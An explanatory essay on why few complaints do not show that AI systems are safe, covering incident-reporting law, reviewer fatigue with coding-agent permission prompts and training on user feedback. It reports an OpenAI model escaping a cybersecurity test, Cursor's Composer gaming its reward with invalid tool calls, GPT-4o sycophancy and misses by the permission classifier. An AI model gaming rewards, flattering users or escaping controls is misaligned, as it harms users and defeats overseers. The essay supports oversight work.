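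Companies have a reason to keep quiet about problems, because a written record can become evidence in a lawsuit. For example, when a US court ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, Judge Amit Mehta criticized how far the company had gone to avoid leaving a paper trail. Google had deleted employees' chats after 24 hours by default and trained staff to avoid certain words. An AI developer that handled safety problems this way could truthfully report that its files contained few incidents, even if many had occurred.

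Outsiders cannot easily tell whether any AI developer does this. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, found no published framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Concluding that these companies have no such framework would be a fairly weak argument from silence, since OpenAI told the institute that it had internal incident plans with staff on call.

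### Confidential reports and limited immunity

Aviation had the same problem in the 1970s. In December 1974 an airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an instruction about when to descend, and all 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly survived. That airline had warned only its own pilots.

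The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by inviting pilots to report their mistakes, but few trusted the agency that could take away their licenses. In 1976 it therefore handed the work to NASA, which can't punish pilots. Under the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA a report with her name on a detachable strip. NASA staff may call her with questions, then return the strip and keep only the anonymous report. If the FAA later learns of the violation some other way, it can still record it but won't fine her or suspend her license, provided that:

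- she sent the report within ten days;
- the violation was inadvertent, and involved no crime or accident;
- it didn't show that she was unfit for the job;
- the FAA hasn't found her in violation during the previous five years.

The scheme's confidentiality lowers *q*, and its waiver gives pilots a personal reason to report, which most people who report AI misbehavior lack. NASA nevertheless warns against using the number of reports to estimate how common a hazard is, because nobody knows what share of incidents people report. The system is good at discovering kinds of danger, but a lack of reports about one airport is poor evidence that the airport is safe.

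A similar waiver could help inside AI companies, for example when an engineer's mistake gives an agent access to the internet during a test. But the FAA's waiver is valuable only because the FAA can punish pilots. AI engineers have no licenses to lose and mainly fear being punished by their employers, which a regulator can't waive. An ordinary user who caught a chatbot lying hasn't broken any rule and needs no immunity.

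Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a safe harbor for outside researchers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). A company would promise not to sue people who test its models in good faith and follow rules on disclosing what they find. It would also promise not to suspend their accounts for this work, or at least to give them a fair appeal. Southen would have needed the second promise more than the first. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre and colleagues also proposed standard flaw reports and a central body to pass them to every affected developer, since a trick that works on one model often works on others.

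### Protection for whistleblowers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees who warn about AI, but only those whose work involves assessing the risk of critical safety incidents (CalMatters, 2025). Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. A programmer on another team who discovers dangerous AI behavior may not qualify.

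Legal protection also depends on what an employee reports. Sayidali and colleagues criticize SB 53 for protecting safety disclosures only when the risk is catastrophic, meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. This criticism is slightly too harsh. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the protections also apply when a company breaks the law's other duties, which include a ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Even so, an employee has to judge whether the risk is large enough or the conduct illegal before she knows whether she is protected.

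Sayidali and colleagues prefer the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill from Senator Chuck Grassley that Congress had not passed when they wrote in August 2026. It would protect employees who reasonably believe there is a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. Their example is the OpenAI model that broke out of a cybersecurity test in 2026 and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It is unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who foresaw this and warned the government. A version that senators proposed as an amendment to the annual defense bill would also cover contractors, who might include raters like Stackhouse.

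Such a law gives people a remedy after retaliation, and a lawsuit takes years. The law would probably help most when the employee has a written record and the company has no other plausible reason for dismissing her.

### What developers must report

Legal duties to report require the company itself to tell the government, so they don't depend on a frightened employee speaking up. The table gives the main rules in the EU, California and New York.

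| Law | Who must report | What | To whom | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring | Serious incidents | National authorities | Within 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread incident or one that disrupts critical infrastructure |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | EU AI Office | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice |
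| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | State Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days; 24 hours, to a body such as the police, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Critical safety incidents | State Department of Financial Services | Within 72 hours |

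The first row matters less for now than it seems to, because the EU moved to postpone most of its rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027 or later. Article 55 already applies to the largest models. China also has a reporting duty, which the Future of Life Institute describes as covering unlawful content and misuse by users.

In the EU, a serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. Mengesha and colleagues think this definition still excludes many harms that most people would call serious. California's much narrower definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and death or injury caused by stolen or altered model weights or by loss of control of a model. It also covers one kind of near miss,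 in which a model deceives its developer to escape its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Suppose a chatbot encourages a user to kill himself, and he does. In the EU, the provider of a large general-purpose model might have to report the death if it accepts that the chatbot contributed. In California, the developer would probably not have to report it, because one death is far below the catastrophic threshold and the developer hadn't lost control of the model.

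Most of the misbehavior that users encounter falls below all of these thresholds. Examples include a made-up tax deduction, an agent that hides a failed installation, and a chatbot that flatters a man into leaving his wife. Many small harms can't be added together to reach California's threshold, because it applies to a single incident. If a chatbot's bad advice costs ten million people $150 each, the damage totals $1.5 billion, but the developer may never have to report any of it.

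Under California's SB 53, the deadline for reporting an incident runs from when the developer discovers it, so a company that doesn't look for incidents has nothing to report. The EU's code of practice partly addresses this by asking the companies that sign it to search media reports, research papers and incident databases, and to give users and other outsiders a clear way to report incidents. SB 53 lets members of the public report incidents directly to the state.

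Outsiders will learn little from these reports. California exempts them from its public records law, and according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, the state will publish only an anonymized annual summary. Mengesha and colleagues note that reports under the EU's two articles go to different authorities, and that no rule requires anyone to combine or publish them. But confidentiality probably makes companies more candid with the regulator.

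Lindsey Gailmard, Drew Spence and Daniel Ho argued in *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025) that governments should collect reports of harm from AI systems in use, as they do for medicines. Governments could then accept reports of single cases far below the catastrophic thresholds and look for patterns. Experience with medicines suggests that such a system would still miss most cases.

### Whether easier reporting would bring too much noise

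The main objection is that easier and safer reporting would attract so many mistaken and malicious reports that staff would miss the serious ones. That depends on how fast false reports increase compared with true ones. Suppose an AI system misbehaves in 1,000 out of a million conversations, and the developer has time to read only 120 reports, which it picks at random.

| Reporting form | True reports | False reports | True reports among the 120 read |
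|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to use | 20 | 100 | 20 |
| Easier | 200 | 1,000 | 20 |
| Easier, with far more noise | 200 | 10,000 | 2 |

*Invented numbers, rounded.*

In the second row, the developer finds as many real problems as before for the same work, and the 200 true reports are likely to cover more kinds of misbehavior. Silence also becomes more informative, because *s* has risen from 2% to 20%. In the third row, the objection is correct, and the developer would be worse off unless it could sort the reports before reading them. It often can, because many reports will describe the same fault, and the developer usually has the conversation, so software can check whether the chatbot said what the user alleges.

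Malicious reports about people are more worrying than malicious reports about chatbots, because there may be no transcript to show whether an engineer ignored a warning. The federal bills partly address this by protecting only employees who reasonably believe what they report. NASA's method also helps. Its staff keep the sender's name until they have checked the report, so they can call the sender with questions.

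## Fatigue and habitual approval

A programmer who supervises a coding agent can reject a command with one click, and nobody will punish him for it. He may still approve a command that deletes his files, because it is the sixtieth request of the afternoon and the other 59 were harmless. Psychologists have described four effects that could contribute:

- Vigilance decrement: people who watch for a signal detect fewer of them as time passes.
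- Habituation: people react less to something the more often they have met it without consequences.
- Low-prevalence effect: people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.
- Deference to automation: people check a machine's work less carefully because they trust the machine.

The log looks the same whichever effect is responsible, but the remedies differ. A break can restore vigilance, for example, but it won't make dangerous commands any more common.

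### Four effects that cause misses

Research on vigilance began in the Second World War, when British radar operators over the Bay of Biscay missed more German submarines the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. In Mackworth's "Clock Test", which Shalev describes in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, people watched a pointer that moved one step every second and reported each time it skipped a step. The pointer skipped 12 times in 20 minutes, or in 1% of its movements. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, detection accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more gradually over the rest of a two-hour session.

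A skipped step is over in a second, while a permission prompt stays on the screen until someone answers it. According to *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, the psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detections don't decline when the signal stays in view. If he was right, the vigilance decrement better explains why an analyst misses something on a live feed than why a programmer approves a bad command.

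Habituation seems to fit the programmer better. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) summarizes older research in which few people paid attention to apps' permission screens, and people accepted consent dialogs that looked like familiar boilerplate. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) examined people who review code written by AI agents. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Approval rates for code written by humans fell over the same period. This suggests habituation, but reviewers who had correctly learned that the agents' code was good would also approve more and comment less. Comparing the number of bugs in code that reviewers approved early and late would help distinguish the two explanations.

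Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner demonstrated the low-prevalence effect in 2005 with an artificial baggage-screening task. When the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%, people's miss rate quadrupled, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study in which specialists missed 30% of cancers in normal clinical work, where cancer is rare, but only 12% of the same cancers when half of the cases were positive. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a screening game found 92% of targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

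*Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains that people raise fewer false alarms when targets are rare. They also inspect fewer objects before giving up. A programmer who has never seen his agent attempt anything dangerous has little reason to read each command to the end.

The evidence on deference is older and mostly comes from industrial automation. *Vigilance and Sustained Attention* describes a 1996 study by Molloy and Parasuraman, in which people monitoring an automated system were slow to notice even a single failure. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites a more recent experiment, in which programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more likely to believe it was secure.

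### Anthropic's permission-prompt experiment

Anthropic's August 2026 experiment is probably the most direct measurement of how often people object to a dangerous action by an AI agent. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to use Claude Code in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for which behavior. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so an approval did no harm.

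Anthropic also gave the same commands to the AI classifier in Claude Code's "auto mode", which decides whether a command can run without the user's approval.

| | Testers | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous commands stopped | 143 (13.6%) | 937 (89%) |
| Stopped by this reviewer but not the other | 6 | 800 |
| Share stopped early in a session | About 17% | No change with session length |
| Share stopped after 50 or more prompts | About 5% | No change with session length |

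Fatigue seems to explain the fall from 17% to 5%, but it accounts for only a small part of the misses. If the testers had stayed at 17% throughout, they would have caught about 179 commands instead of 143. Most of the misses would have happened anyway, perhaps because testers arrived already in the habit of approving prompts, didn't understand the commands, or didn't care what happened to somebody else's code.

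Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% comes from comparing different people. If hasty testers got through more prompts, some of that fall reflects who reached the fiftieth prompt rather than the effect of 50 prompts on them.

People approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval before starting work, so they do object often to some requests. This gap doesn't measure inattention, because users can reject a safe plan when they prefer a different design, while most single commands are harmless and give them no reason to object.

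Many users are silent about dangerous commands because they have arranged not to be asked about them. As of June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a standing rule that approves some commands in advance, and nearly all of these users had rules broad enough to let the agent run almost any code. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

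The testers may have been less careful than real users because they had no project of their own to lose. But they also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful. The planted commands were clearly dangerous, and testers might have caught even fewer if the danger had been less obvious.

A real user also knows what he wants done, which the testers largely did not. The classifier is weak at inferring this. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user intended, the classifier missed 17%. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, if a user asks Claude to "clean up" a set of changes and Claude tries to overwrite the project's shared history, the classifier has to guess whether the user meant that, while the user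 already knows he didn't.

Anthropic was also comparing its own product with the alternative, and it has a commercial interest in agents that work without interruptions. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is probably too large for these problems to explain entirely, but 13.6% is a poor estimate of how often programmers would catch a dangerous command in their own work. An independent study of programmers working on their own projects would be more convincing.

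Other evidence supports the idea that approval is often habitual. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 about seven types of agent action, such as running destructive commands or reading secret files, and 64% often approved at least one type without close review. This was also common among careful developers. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote and 67% among the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Knowing about the risks evidently doesn't prevent habitual approval either, since the share was 70% among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, compared with 43% among those who knew of none. People who use agents heavily may both hear about more problems and approve more actions, but the difference persisted when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and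 how long people had used agents. The survey does, however, rely on volunteers' descriptions of their own habits.

### Do tired reviewers judge worse or object less?

The testers who had seen many prompts may have become worse at recognizing danger, or they may have recognized it as well as before but become more reluctant to object. Signal detection theory can distinguish these explanations.

The theory assumes that each command gives the reviewer some impression of danger. Dangerous commands make a stronger impression on average, but some safe commands look alarming and some dangerous ones look innocent. The reviewer rejects a command if the impression is stronger than a threshold, which psychologists call the criterion. Her discrimination, written *d′*, is the distance between the average impressions of dangerous and safe commands, in standard deviations. In the usual version of the theory,

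*d′* = *z*(*s*) − *z*(*f*),

where *s* and *f* are still the shares of dangerous and safe commands she rejects, and *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve.

Early in a session, *s* was about 17%. Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers rejected safe commands, so 3% is again a rough guess for *f*. Then *d′* = −0.95 − (−1.88) = 0.93. After 50 prompts, *s* was 5%, and *z*(*s*) was −1.64. If discrimination stayed at 0.93, *z*(*f*) must have fallen to −2.57, or a false-alarm rate of about 0.5%. A reviewer who had only become more reluctant to object would reject about one safe command in 200, instead of about one in 33.

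If she still rejected 3% of safe commands, her discrimination would have fallen from 0.93 to 0.24, so she could hardly tell dangerous commands from safe ones. Alternatively, she might have stopped reading most prompts. If she read 29% of them as well as ever and approved the rest unread, she would catch 5% of dangerous commands and reject about 0.9% of safe ones.

| What changed after 50 prompts | Safe commands rejected | Rejections in 10,000 safe commands |
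|---|---|---|
| She needs stronger signs of danger before she objects | 0.5% | 50 |
| She approves 71% of prompts without reading them | 0.9% | 90 |
| She is worse at telling dangerous commands from safe ones | 3% | 300 |

*Calculated from a fall in hits from 17% to 5%, with 3% false alarms at the start.*

To decide between these explanations, Anthropic would need the testers' responses to safe commands from both early and late in their sessions. A thousand late responses would probably be enough to rule out either 0.5% or 3%. Separating 0.5% from 0.9% would take many thousands of responses, and they would need to come from many people because a few very cautious testers could account for most of the rejections.

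Varying how obvious the danger is would also help. A reviewer who has stopped reading will approve even a command to erase the whole disk, but one who only needs stronger signs of danger will still reject it. The 2025 review of vigilance research describes a 2021 experiment by McCarley and Yamani that used this approach. They found all three changes: worse discrimination, a stricter criterion and more lapses, in which people failed to respond at all. When other researchers applied the method to a larger set of data, lapses explained what had looked like worse discrimination.

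Older research is divided. In 1977 the psychologist John Swets concluded that people nearly always adopt a stricter criterion as time passes, and that this often explains the whole decline in detections. A 1995 analysis of 42 later studies found that discrimination also fell in the great majority of conditions. In 2016 Thomson and colleagues argued that many such findings were an artifact. If people already raise almost no false alarms, the false-alarm rate can hardly fall, so a stricter criterion shows up only as fewer hits and looks like worse discrimination. *The vigilance decrement* accepts that this can happen but rejects the conclusion that discrimination never declines. Permission prompts could easily produce the same artifact, because even a fresh tester would be expected to reject only about three of 100 safe commands.

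The answer affects what a developer should do, because clearer prompts could help reviewers who struggle to tell dangerous actions from safe ones, but not reviewers who don't read the prompts. It also affects how seriously to take a tired reviewer's objection. The objection multiplies the odds that an action is dangerous by about ten if she has only become more reluctant to object, but by less than two if she has mostly lost the ability to tell dangerous actions from safe ones.

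A stricter criterion can be reasonable. According to the psychologist Angus Craig, people in vigilance experiments start out expecting too many signals, and report fewer as they learn the true rate. A programmer who learns that nearly all of his agent's commands are safe should also want stronger evidence before he interrupts it, at least when he can undo the damage. If a command could wipe a company's customer database, even a very small chance of danger justifies reading it.

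### Tired and hurried raters

Paid raters may judge AI answers for hours at a time, so they might also tire and start approving answers out of habit. The recent evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence on permission prompts.

*Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) tracked raters who compared pairs of AI answers. It reports that rating quality fell by 0.08 an hour among raters who simply chose the better answer, 0.06 among those who used a five-point scale, and 0.03 among those who used the study's own, more detailed method. Only five people used each method, so one careless rater could have produced the differences.

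*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) looked for raters on "autopilot", who repeat the same label without thinking. Its three raters were labeling the sentiment of texts, not judging AI answers. Over successive batches, their average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4–1.5 to 1.7–1.9, with the clearest increase in two of the three. Long runs became more common in the same batches where agreement between the raters fell most steeply. Careful raters would also produce longer runs if the later texts were more alike, so the study is suggestive at best.

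A rater's pace can be misleading too. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), people read 60 pairs of stories and rated them on six dimensions. Their median times per pair ranged from 108 to 418 seconds. Each pair contained about 1,000 words, so someone who took 108 seconds had to read more than 550 words a minute, even with no time spent on the ratings. The researchers kept the data of one fast rater, a professional reader whose pace stayed steady. A steady pace is some evidence against growing fatigue, but someone who skimmed every pair would also have a steady pace.

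Even rested raters contradict themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of AI answers twice, three days apart, and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. Ignoring ties, people with stable preferences who recorded them correctly only 80% of the time would be just as inconsistent, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Inconsistency alone therefore doesn't prove fatigue. To detect fatigue, a developer has to give raters the material in random order and compare their early and late answers.

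That study also excluded 151 of its 972 judgments because they were incomplete, the rater had failed an attention check or the rater had otherwise behaved abnormally. Excluding bad judgments improves a dataset, but in a fatigue study it could remove the effects of fatigue from the data.

Most of the public evidence on time pressure is testimony. Ed Stackhouse, for example, warned Congress about the deadlines for rating Google's Bard. The software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when in a hurry. This testimony doesn't measure how many more faults a rater misses with one minute per answer than with five. A developer could measure that fairly cheaply by giving different raters different amounts of time to check answers with known faults.

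### Breaks and fewer prompts

In Mackworth's experiments, a half-hour break after the first 30 minutes fully restored people's performance. A phone message encouraging them to try harder also improved it sharply, but warning them to expect more signals at a certain time had no effect. Breaks are a sensible precaution for raters and analysts with long shifts. They can't help much with permission prompts, because even testers early in their sessions approved about 83% of the dangerous commands.

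Reducing the number of prompts seems more promising. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents involving agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the action was approved automatically, and some users had chosen this setting to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) modeled a reviewer who tires, without testing real people, and showed that asking about more actions can make an agent less safe. Figures from Anthropic's experiment illustrate this. Suppose a user who sees every command catches 5% of the dangerous ones. If a filter sends him only the riskiest commands, suppose he stays as alert as a tester early in a session and catches 17% of the dangerous ones he sees. The filter then improves safety as long as it sends him more than about 29% of the dangerous commands, since 29%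 × 17% is about 5%.

An experiment with real people was less encouraging. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant for a day of errands. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond the task, for example by announcing publicly that the user was traveling. Some participants reviewed every action, some reviewed only those that an AI model had not already allowed, and some set rules in advance to allow, block or ask about each kind of action.

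| Who decided | Average prompts per person | Excessive actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The participant, for every action | 18 | 59.6% |
| An AI model, then the participant | 10 | 53.9% |
| The participant's own rules, then the participant | 10.9 | 39.6% |

People who saw fewer prompts didn't check them better. Although seven of the ten prompts in the group with an AI model were for excessive actions, participants blocked slightly fewer of these actions than those who saw all 18 prompts. That difference may be due to chance. The group with its own rules did clearly worse than the group that was asked to approve every action. Most of the rules these participants wrote were set to "ask", and they approved two thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Perhaps writing rules made them feel protected, but the experiment didn't test this.

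The session lasted only about 11 minutes, so Yan's results can't show whether fewer prompts help people who are tired. Some approvals may also not have been mistakes. Most participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, a call nobody had asked for but many people would welcome.

The content of a prompt may matter as much as the number of prompts. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script could do anything. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected the exact changes to their code were less likely to approve four types of risky action without close review. These developers may have been more careful to begin with, but a prompt that showed which files a command would delete would give a careful person something to check.

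### Planted checks

Airports in many countries already test their screeners with planted threats. Software adds a fake weapon to the X-ray image of a real bag and, if the screener spots it, immediately tells her it was planted. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested whether planting targets also helps people find real ones. In their first experiment, 102 students searched for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the displays. Adding 50 displays with a planted T and giving feedback after each helped the students find more of the other Ts without a noticeable increase in false alarms.

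When students searched for two different letters, how much better they got at noticing each letter depended on how often the researchers had planted it. An AI developer that plants only file-deleting commands may therefore teach users to notice deletions but do little to help them notice a command that sends a password to a stranger.

The wider evidence is mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe's group tried, including slower responses and searching in pairs. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find rare targets, but the bursts also increased false alarms. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases didn't improve sensitivity compared with having two people check each image.

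Planted checks are still worth using even if they don't make reviewers more attentive. A developer that shows its reviewers 200 harmless copies of dangerous commands will learn roughly what share they catch, which it can't learn from their silence. Anthropic's experiment was a check of this kind. Reviewers should know that some prompts are tests, but they shouldn't be able to tell which ones.

### Automated review

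An automated classifier doesn't get tired. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode, which uses such a classifier, the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. It cited the experiment and real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because people may choose manual approval for riskier work and because it leaves out every session that wasn't flagged.

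The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff. It missed 17% of real excessive actions, but that figure comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a significantly higher miss rate, partly because the classifier doesn't check some file edits. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to important systems.

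In the experiment, the testers caught only six commands that the classifier allowed, so requiring human approval as well would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to just 89.6%. Real users might catch more because they know what they asked for, but they might also defer to a classifier that is usually right.

However, a classifier can miss the same kind of command in every session. Suppose it always allows a particular dangerous command, which comes up in 100 users' sessions. If the users were asked to approve the command, and each had an independent 5% chance of rejecting it, there would be a 99% chance that at least one would reject it, and a developer who investigated that rejection could discover the problem. In auto mode, none of them sees a prompt. They may notice the damage later, but their silence when the command runs is no evidence that it was safe.

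## Training on feedback that rewards the absence of complaint

Developers use complaints and ratings both to measure how AI systems behave and to train them, which changes what a lack of complaints means.

Suppose a developer uses reinforcement learning to reward a system when the user doesn't complain. Training then lowers the share of replies that draw a complaint, which is *m* × *s* + (1 − *m*) × *f*, where *m* is again the share of replies in which the system misbehaves.

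The system can lower this share by misbehaving less, which reduces *m*. But it can also misbehave in ways that users don't notice or don't mind, which reduces *s*, or avoid correct answers that annoy people, which reduces *f*.

Suppose a system misbehaves in 10% of its replies and users report 10% of those cases, with no false alarms. Users then complain about 1% of replies. If training cuts this to 0.5%, the system may be misbehaving half as often, or it may be misbehaving twice as often in ways that users report only 2.5% of the time. The developer sees the same fall in complaints either way. Training makes whatever escapes complaint more common, so the second outcome can occur without the model intending to deceive anyone.

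### When a refusal draws more complaints than the harm

In a hypothetical case, 1,000 users ask a chatbot how to read their partner's private messages. If it refuses, 20% press thumbs-down because they wanted the instructions. If it helps, only 2% do, perhaps because the instructions didn't work. The partners never see the conversations, so they can't complain. The chatbot receives a reward of −1 for each complaint and 0 for silence.

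| What the chatbot does | Users it helps to spy | Complaints | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always refuses | 0 | 200 | −0.20 |
| Refuses half the time | 500 | 110 | −0.11 |
| Always helps | 1,000 | 20 | −0.02 |

Training favors the chatbot that always helps, and complaints fall by 90%. For these requests, *s* is 2% and *f* is 20%, so silence is evidence against the system. Training on silence therefore makes the system worse, even though the drop in complaints looks like a great improvement.

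In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which replies from Meta's chatbot would get a "love" reaction, a heart that users gave to about 0.1% of replies. The model sometimes gave valid refusals low scores because users seldom react warmly to them. Filtering the training data hardly helped, so the researchers relied on a separate safety reward to counteract the bias.

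A system can also avoid a bad score by producing something that the developer doesn't count. Cursor, which makes programming software, retrains its Composer model on users' responses as often as every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company at first discarded examples in which the model made an invalid tool request, such as a badly formed command to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, since a discarded example couldn't lower its reward. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward didn't penalise it for code it never wrote. Cursor caught the second problem by monitoring how often the model edited code, and changed the reward.

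### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of training on user approval is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update made the chatbot much more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them when it shouldn't have. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the update in detail.

OpenAI trained the model on several reward signals at once, including whether answers were correct, safe and popular with users. For this update it added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself.

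OpenAI then tested the combined update. Offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared questions before release, generally looked good. In an A/B test, which compares versions by giving them to different groups of users, the small number of people who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, said that the model "felt" slightly off. No evaluation in the launch process tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI's Model Spec discouraged it. OpenAI weighed the testers' impressions against the good test results and decided to launch.

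The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

| Signal | What it indicated | Its role |
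|---|---|---|
| Thumbs ratings used in training | Users liked agreeable answers | Positive, and probably part of the cause |
| Offline evaluations | Good results on what they measured | Positive, but silent about sycophancy |
| A/B test | Users liked the update | Positive, and decisive for the launch |
| Launch evaluation for sycophancy | None existed | Silent |
| Expert testers | Something felt slightly off | Overruled |
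| Public reaction after launch | The chatbot flattered people absurdly | Helped to bring about the rollback |

Willison (2025), in a blog post also titled *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust evaluations and A/B tests over its testers' doubts. Whether this was a mistake at the time depends on how often testers have such doubts about good updates, which OpenAI doesn't report. Suppose that 80% of sycophantic updates and 60% of good ones do well in A/B tests. A good A/B result then multiplies the odds that an update is sycophantic by 1.33, so it is slight evidence of a problem. If testers have doubts about 50% of sycophantic updates but only 10% of good ones, their doubts multiply the odds by 5. Together, the two signals would raise an initial 10% chance of sycophancy to about 43%, provided they are otherwise unrelated. On these invented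 numbers, OpenAI should have investigated before launching.

For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for The New York Times. Their account makes the warning sound clearer than OpenAI's does. OpenAI says its hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss it. Both could be true if the discussion never became part of the formal test results.

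The episode is also evidence that user reports are useful. OpenAI's most vocal users complained immediately, and within days the company had withdrawn a model that had passed its evaluations. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company thanked everyone who had spoken up. People who post publicly can show each other examples, such as ChatGPT telling a user that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential, but someone in an A/B test sees only their own conversations and may simply enjoy the praise.

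Complaints were less effective against milder flattery. Sam Altman said the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, these included the March version that OpenAI had just restored. In March, company leaders had received emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. These emails were enthusiastic, so a system that counted only complaints would have missed the warning in them.

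Complaints can also count against an improvement. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which was less validating. Outside experts judged it safer, but some users complained that it was colder and that they had lost a friend.

It is unclear how much of the April problem came from the thumbs ratings. The Times reports that OpenAI's teams blamed it on giving too much weight to conversations users liked. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

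### Ratings that are missing not at random

Most users never rate an answer. This would matter less if raters were a random sample, but people who love or hate an answer are more likely to rate it than people who find it adequate. Statisticians call such data "missing not at random" because whether a rating is missing depends on what it would have been.

Suppose a developer tests two chatbots, one candid and one flattering, on 1,000 users each.

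| User's opinion | Chance of rating | Candid: users | Candid: ratings | Flattering: users | Flattering: ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loves the answer | 10% | 50 | 5 up | 200 | 20 up |
| Thinks it is fine | 1% | 800 | 8 up | 700 | 7 up |
| Dislikes it | 4% | 150 | 6 down | 100 | 4 down |
| Share positive | | 85% | 68% | 90% | 87% |

*Invented numbers.*

The flattering chatbot is ahead by five percentage points among all users but by 19 among those who rate, because more of its users love its answers, and users who love the answers rate most often. Weighting the ratings could correct this if the developer knew how likely each group was to rate. But even if every user rated, the flattering chatbot would still be ahead, because ratings measure what users like.

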